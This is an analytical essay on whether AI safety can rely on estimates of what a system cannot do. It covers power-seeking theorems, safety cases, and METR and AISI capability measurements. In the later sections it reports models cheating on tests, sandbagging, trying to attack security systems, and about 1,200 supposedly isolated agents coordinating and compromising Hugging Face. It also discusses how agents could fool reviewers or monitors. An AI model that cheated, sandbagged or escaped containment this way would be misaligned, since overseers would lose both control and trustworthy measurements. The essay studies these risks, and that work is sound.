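Garrabrant becomes very worried when a proposal lacks these kinds of robustness, partly because of a forecast. He thinks AI is at an early point on a curve that will rise steeply before it levels off, so he expects people to build the more powerful versions. A reader who expects slow progress can discount that part of the worry and still use his three questions, which don't depend on the forecast.

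Garrabrant accepts that builders may have to knowingly rely on a fragile design, but he warns them not to push it too far. To follow that advice, they need some idea of where the design would break. One commenter who works on AIs that only answer questions said his designs were safe at any scale as long as the AI stayed in its box, and unsafe otherwise, so he knew what to watch. Another commenter, with experience in complex systems, warned that properties that seem independent of scale usually hold over only a few orders of magnitude. A design that works at ten times the present scale might therefore still fail at a thousand times.

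Another reader was less concerned about scaling down, because engineers can test whether a part of the system is well above the level it needs. For example, if an AI correctly predicts people's reactions in ten thousand varied cases, that is good evidence that it can predict them. Engineers learn less from tests when scaling up, because an AI that fails to fool a reviewer in ten thousand attempts may be unable to, or may not have found the right approach yet.

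A researcher at Conjecture, an AI safety company, later applied scaling down to research plans as well as to AI systems. Seeing most of a network's thinking might not be enough to catch every problem before it does damage, because the harmful plan might be in the part people can't see. This is so even if, as some people argue, seeing all of it would be enough.

### How unequal can the parts of a system be?

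Readers of Yudkowsky's article were debating relative scale before Garrabrant named it. The one who doubted that large gaps in power would open up unnoticed was almost certainly Christiano, because another commenter called him Paul and Christiano was commenting on Arbital by December 2015.

MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, gives an example of such a gap. In a deliberately crude design, one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and another part chooses actions and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the part that acts becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it may try to make the beliefs rosier instead of improving the world. The agent could also cause trouble if the belief-forming part became too strong.

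Christiano thought that safety in such a case would be nice to have but was a lot to ask for. He expected the AI systems designing new AI systems to notice any massive gap. He was also less troubled by a design that failed when the gap was massive if its designers could say fairly precisely how small the gap had to be for the design to be safe.

The other commenter replied that the designers should have made the AI detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part, suspend the AI or fail safely in some other way. But to define "too far", the designers would have to know how large a gap is safe, which is the same knowledge Christiano proposed to rely on. He expected the gap to stay small, while the other commenter wanted the system to ensure that it did. This is safer if the detector can measure the gap correctly, but not if the stronger part can mislead it.

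A commenter on Garrabrant's article suggested that a small gap might come from the way developers train a network, through a long series of gradient updates that each adjust its weights slightly. The commenter's own scheme probably required that one more update not make a network much better. Suppose a checker can cope with a writer up to 5 points better than itself on some scale of skill, and each update adds at most 0.01 points. If the checker is a copy of the writer from 100 updates ago, the writer is at most 1 point ahead.

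Another commenter objected that this works less well when the two parts do different jobs. Training might improve a network's skill at writing fakes faster than its skill at spotting them. If writing improves by 0.02 points per update and spotting by 0.01, the gap reaches 5 points after 500 updates, even though no single update changed much. So designers would also have to measure how quickly each skill improves. If they can, they have a bound with a stated margin, which they can use in the decision rule like any other bound.

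### Selling insurance with better predictions

DragonGod, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, argued against expecting AI to gain enormous power from greater intelligence. After reading the forum heavily in 2017, DragonGod got the impression that a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from one video frame of a falling apple. They later decided that this ability was somewhere between magic and nonsense, and that each improvement in intelligence might bring much less practical benefit than the one before.

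The argument measures practical benefit in money, since people can exchange money for most other kinds of power. Suppose you sell insurance that pays $1 million if a certain event happens to the customer, and the customer will pay at most $100,000 for it. If you are 90% sure that the event won't happen, your expected payout is $100,000, so you at best break even. The better you can tell which customers are safe, the more you make on each one you insure.

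| Confidence that the event won't happen | Expected payout | Expected profit | Gain from the latest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $100,000 | $0 | – |
| 99% | $10,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 99.9% | $1,000 | $99,000 | $9,000 |
| 99.99% | $100 | $99,900 | $900 |

DragonGod counted each row as an equal improvement in prediction, because the error rate falls tenfold each time. Yet each improvement earns only a tenth as much as the one before. DragonGod suspected that the same might be true of other mental abilities, extra computing power, and an AI's efforts to improve itself. If so, building a strongly superhuman AI would take a huge effort. DragonGod presented this as an idea to investigate, and acknowledged that prediction is only one part of intelligence.

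The arithmetic is right, but the shrinking gains depend on the bet. The insurer can never make more than $100,000 from a customer, so the gains from better accuracy have to shrink. Suppose instead that a plan works only if 1,000 independent predictions are all correct. At 99% accuracy, it works about once in 23,000 attempts, at 99.9% it works 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it works 90% of the time. The improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%, which was worth only $900 to the insurer, more than doubles the plan's chance of success.

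How much a system has already improved also matters. In the insurance example, the first improvement earns $90,000 of the possible $100,000. An AI that has not yet made such an improvement still has most of the benefit left to gain, even if DragonGod is right about the shape of the curve.

If returns do diminish sharply, the guessing claim becomes less important for abilities far beyond those of current systems. Designers could be more confident, for instance, that an AI won't invent a new branch of physics overnight. The p in the decision rule would then be lower, so some repairs would no longer be worth making. Sudden, enormous gains would also be less likely, so a pausing agent would have fewer of them to catch. But diminishing returns wouldn't stop the payroll agent from reading a password that an engineer left in a file. And the search claim isn't affected, since it would apply even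 to an AI that never improved.

### Do only perfect agents seek power?

Another objection to the omnipotence test is that it is easiest to apply to an agent that always picks the best available option, and real systems don't. In 2021 Turner, the critic of unlimited search, and several colleagues studied environments that an agent can observe completely. They proved that for most reward functions (rules that score outcomes), an optimal agent stays alive and keeps its options open, which they called seeking power. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal.

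The simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and be killed at once by a ghost, or go right and finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values one of these three endings at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0. There are six ways to assign those values.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Highest-valued ending | Lowest-valued ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
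| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Ghost |

An agent that picks the ending it values most survives in four cases out of six. So does an agent that picks the ending it values least. An agent that picks an ending at random survives two times in three. All three tend to survive, despite choosing differently, because two of the three endings require it.

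The general theorem is about retargetability. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as the endings in which the player dies and those in which the player survives. Let θ stand for the agent's settings, such as the values in one row of the table, and let p(B | θ) be the probability that an agent with those settings ends up in B. Suppose that whenever some settings make A more likely than B, there are n ways to rearrange them that make B more likely than A, and that no two of these rearrangements ever produce the same settings. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ,

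(number that make B more likely) ≥ n × (number that make A more likely).

The proof matches each setting that favours A with n settings that favour B, without counting any setting twice. In the table, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or with the apple's turns each of the two fatal rows into a row where the best agent survives. So n is 2, and there are four safe rows for two fatal ones. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left, because changing its settings doesn't change what it does.

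These results weaken the assumption about how well an agent chooses, but they still depend on the agent being able to reach the outcome it has chosen. Turner and Tadepalli compare their random agent to somebody who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than one who turns the steering wheel at random.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps, shows why this ability matters. After 1,000 steps, far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room than if they have stayed. An agent that can reach any of those screens and picks the one it values most will therefore usually leave. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn how to get out. No choice of rewards for the items in the game will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in the way the theorem requires.

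Turner and Tadepalli then consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. The first room contains a key. If the rewards favour the key, the agent may stay there, and if somebody swaps the two rewards, it goes to get the sword. They suspect that algorithms often seem impressive because people can retarget them in this way, and they expect better algorithms to be more retargetable. If so, systems could begin to seek power as they become more competent, long before they are optimal.

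The theorem's counting argument predicts survival only for agents that choose according to consequences. Suppose four of the player's five possible moves are fatal. If the agent assigns a value to each move without considering where it leads, most settings favour one of the four fatal moves. If it assigns values to final outcomes, most settings favour the one move that keeps the player alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents that can be retargeted only over moves less worrying but also less useful.

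The word "most" refers to a count of possible settings, but developers don't choose settings at random. Suppose the payroll agent could bring about twelve outcomes, nine of which require the administrator's account. If each outcome were equally likely to be its favourite, there would be a 75% chance that its favourite required the account. But the company has trained the agent to fix bugs, which makes some outcomes much more likely favourites than others. The 75% is an estimate for somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goals, so it can't simply be used as p in the decision rule.

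The theorem also doesn't cover every agent that people might build. Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply it to some partially observable environments with infinitely many states. They also note that seeking power isn't always bad, since people might want a mapping robot to avoid being switched off. They label the step from games to AI systems that take power from people as speculation.

The largest gap is between the reward that developers use in training and the goals a network ends up with. Training on a reward changes a network's weights, but the network may not pursue that reward in new situations. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore predicts that trained agents will tend to seek power for most reward functions only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. Before applying this prediction to a network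 that has learned something else, developers would have to show that changing the reward reliably changes which outcomes the network brings about.

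## How well developers have judged what their systems cannot do

The guessing claim is true only if people's estimates of what an AI can't do are wrong often enough to matter. If developers nearly always judged these limits correctly, p in the decision rule would be tiny, and most designs could safely keep their capability bounds. The record from 2025 and 2026 is short but long enough to test the claim.

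A developer's estimate of what its system cannot do can be wrong in several ways. Suppose the company with the payroll agent believes that the agent can't get a bad change past the reviewer. The company has made a measurement error if the agent already has that skill and the tests miss it. It has made a forecasting error if the tests are right today but the agent gains the skill sooner than expected. It has made a containment error if it knows how skilled the agent is but wrongly expects a locked account to stop the agent. These errors need different fixes, since better tests would not make the locked account more secure.

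### Arguing that a system is too weak to do harm

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what one might look like for advanced AI. The developer would have to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

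The simplest argument they describe is an inability argument, which tries to show that the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. It is a capability bound with evidence attached. The argument has six premises:

1. A red team (people who try to make a system fail before anyone else does) has identified ways in which the AI or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
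2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are easier to test than the real thing. An AI that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The AI fails the proxy tasks, even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the AI has it.
5. The AI will still fail the tasks later, even as it learns or as people modify it.
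6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the AI are.

Only the third premise is a plain test result. The fifth is a forecast, and the others are about whether the test measures the right thing. Clymer and colleagues think the premise about the red team could be hard to justify because no one considers every strategy. Users also combine models with other software, called scaffolding, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for a given task. Developers might argue instead that improvements in scaffolding will be small, or that they can monitor progress and test again.

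In a control argument, developers concede that the AI would be dangerous if it were unrestricted, but try to show that it can't get past the restrictions. This still depends on a limit to the AI's capabilities, so control arguments fail the omnipotence test, as inability arguments do. A trustworthiness argument could pass, because it rests on the claim that the AI would behave well even though it could do serious harm. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, as systems become more powerful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that inability can't remain the main argument, because if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross the thresholds that developers consider dangerous.

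Inability arguments may fail before that point. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imagined model whose developers couldn't rule out that it was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. If such a model fails a proxy task, it may be unable to do the task or it may not have tried. Fine-tuning should help developers tell the difference, but the argument then depends heavily on fine-tuning working.

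### What OpenAI now requires before training

OpenAI decides which precautions a model needs by its level of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. When the company leaves out a safeguard because a model is below the threshold, it is in effect relying on the model's inability to cause severe harm.

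OpenAI's more recent guidelines rely less on the model being weak. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for getting good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

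The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to internal or external use of a model. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another employee must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, and any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also be ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability.

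This is close to the pausing claim, but Yudkowsky's system stops when it detects an ability nobody has approved. OpenAI's run stops when an alert goes unanswered or a premise of the safety case comes into doubt, so an ability that set off no alert wouldn't stop it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on barriers during training because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should train without live Internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the barriers. This approach relies more on an estimate of the models' abilities than Yudkowsky would like.

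### Why a long time horizon is hard to measure

Before developers can claim that a model falls short of a threshold, they need a scale to measure it on. One of the best known is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which the curve passes through 50%. It therefore measures how hard a task the AI can do rather than how long the AI can work.

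The curve has roughly the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR needed longer tasks to keep up, so in January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). But according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8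 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The formula shows why. Suppose each of the 31 long tasks takes ten hours and β is 1. A model with a 100-hour horizon should succeed at about 91% of them and a model with a 200-hour horizon at about 95%, a difference of one or two tasks. One faulty task or lucky guess could therefore double or halve the estimate. Running each task many times helps less than one might expect. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third.

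GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, often cheated, getting credit for tasks it hadn't done in the intended way. METR found that it cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. R&D World reports METR's results from counting the attempts in three ways.

| How METR counts attempts that involve cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
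| Leaves them out | 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although they all come from the same runs. METR (2026) considers none of them a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model can do. It is the wrong choice for a safety argument, because a model that finds an unintended way to pass a test has shown an ability that may be the one that matters. The watched payroll agent was dangerous for this reason.

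Measurement errors can also overstate what a system can do. In March, METR (2026) found that any noise in its figures for human working time probably inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models. One correction would lower them by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. The same noise probably makes the 80% horizons too low, by perhaps 20%.

A long horizon on software tasks also doesn't imply broad power. METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. So a designer can't use the software horizon as a bound, or as a warning, for everything else an AI might do.

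### Two trends that new models overtook

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar measure for cybersecurity, with a stricter standard of 80% success. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest.

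In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. It then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both did substantially better than either trend implied. AISI doesn't yet know whether these results are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

The horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year if it doubles every 8 months, as in the November estimate, and by a factor of 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months, as in the February one. Suppose a developer argues that an attack is safely out of reach because it would take an expert 16 times as long as the tasks its model can do. Four doublings would close that gap. They would take 32 months at the November rate, 19 months at the February rate, and less if the horizon keeps growing as fast as it has with the newer models.

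AISI didn't offer either trend as a forecast and warns against reading its curve as a fixed law, so the forecasting error would be that of anyone who had relied on the curve. Their mistake would have been partly excusable, because the February estimate looked stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But that check tests whether the estimate depends too much on one past model, and the error came from the next two models.

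AISI's figures also understate what the models can do, because it deliberately limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare new models with old ones. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In a separate test, AISI allowed 40 times as many tokens and found that performance would probably still have improved with more. A safety argument requires an upper estimate of what a model can do, and a measurement that works well for comparing models over time can be a poor upper estimate.

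That separate test uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges, one in 6 out of 10 attempts and the other in 3 out of 10. A developer who had tested only the earlier version of the same model would have had an out-of-date bound on what it could do. But both networks were small and undefended, the model started with access to them, and AISI doesn't claim that the result would carry over to a defended system. The model is also plainly limited, since it failed 7 out of 10 attempts on one of these undefended networks.

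### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings for its models rose quickly in 2026. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High, and GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at that level. In August OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached it. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

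OpenAI did not misjudge GPT-5.3-Codex. That model stayed the same, and OpenAI never claimed in February that no model would be Critical by September. The bound now applied to a different system. A company that had built its safeguards on the premise that "our models can't do this" would have had about seven months before the premise became false.

The August announcement also illustrates the guessing claim. OpenAI tightened its controls because it could no longer show that Astra lacked the capability. It did not wait for proof that Astra had it, which came three and a half weeks later. The first evidence was a perfect score on a public test, but the answers might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI then built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess the model against a hardened browser and operating system.

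Once OpenAI had given up the inability argument, it had to show that Astra would behave well and that its safeguards would hold. In one test, it gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is evidence that Astra is trustworthy, but such a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to set up. OpenAI had found this out with another model in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff who used a long-running model internally saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so it suspended access and wrote new tests.

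### Agents that were meant to be isolated

The clearest containment error came in the same month, when agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

An estimate of risk depends heavily on whether the agents are isolated. If each agent, working alone, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a barrier, there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents will succeed, but the others will stay behind it. If the agents can pass messages, one success is enough for all of them to get through. A developer could therefore measure a single agent's ability perfectly and still badly underestimate what the group would do.

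The bound failed even though the agents were nowhere near all-powerful, and OpenAI has since concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) alone to contain highly capable models. From tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI also believes that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the incident, though this is only the company's own judgement. If so, it had a barrier that would have worked and hadn't put it where it was needed, which fits the pattern of the password left in a repository.

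### Estimates that erred on the side of danger

Some evidence favours people who trust upper estimates. METR couldn't measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and that it wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. An upper estimate can be reliable despite very poor measurement if the margin is wide enough, just as we can be sure that a beginner won't beat the world chess champion without knowing how good the beginner is. However, METR's reasoning does depend on the developer's figures and on a trend that might break.

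A randomized experiment on people in biology offers a better test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the Internet or the Internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the Internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anyone who expected the models to make novices competent in the laboratory because the models know biology would have overestimated them.

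Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports a very different result. AISI found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult piece of virology as those using only the Internet. Part of the explanation may be that writing a protocol is a proxy task, since someone can write a good plan and still lack the practical skill to carry it out. But AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, so the two sets of results are not easy to reconcile.

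The trial by Hong and colleagues is also weaker evidence of inability than it appears. So few people finished the series that the gap between the groups comes to about one person. Combining the results of the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial didn't find a benefit, but it didn't rule out a doubling of the success rate either. Because it tested models from the middle of 2025, a developer could fairly cite it as a reason to doubt alarming claims about those models, but it wouldn't support a safety case for a model released a year later.

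### How large is the chance that a bound fails?

I don't think anybody can turn this record into a value for p. To do that, researchers would need a list of specific claims, such as "this model can't do this task within six months", each with a stated probability and a later check. If developers were 99% confident in each of 200 such claims and 20 turned out false instead of the expected two, they would have underestimated their error rate by a factor of ten. Nobody seems to have published a list like that. The cases that reach the public are a biased sample, because a barrier makes the news only when it fails.

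The record shows that p depends heavily on the claim. A claim may deserve a lot of confidence if it covers one fixed model, a well-defined task and the next few weeks, and leaves a wide margin. METR's judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly of that kind. A claim that a company's models will stay below a threshold for two years deserves very little confidence. Developers can't give a meaningful upper estimate when the tests have run out of hard tasks, as AISI's and METR's nearly have.

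None of these errors is evidence of unlimited capability, and the guessing claim does not depend on such evidence. The 11,400-hour figure is the top of a confidence interval, and it is so large because METR had almost no data on long tasks. A model that overtakes a trend still has a finite level of capability, and 1,200 agents that break out of one environment have got past only one set of barriers.

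### Setting a ceiling on capability

Developers could also decide in advance how capable a system may become, rather than guess what it can't do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as trust in the safeguards grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its capabilities far exceeded what people can understand. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits.

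An estimate of what a system cannot do is only as reliable as the measure used to make it. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Because perplexity doesn't rely on tasks of limited length, it can't run out of tasks that are long enough, as METR's and AISI's tests have.

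However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values because they come from the company's internal code. The failure to capture reasoning is serious because AISI found that models do better when they can use more tokens, which doesn't change their perplexity. Operators could therefore make a model considerably more capable while it stayed under the perplexity ceiling.
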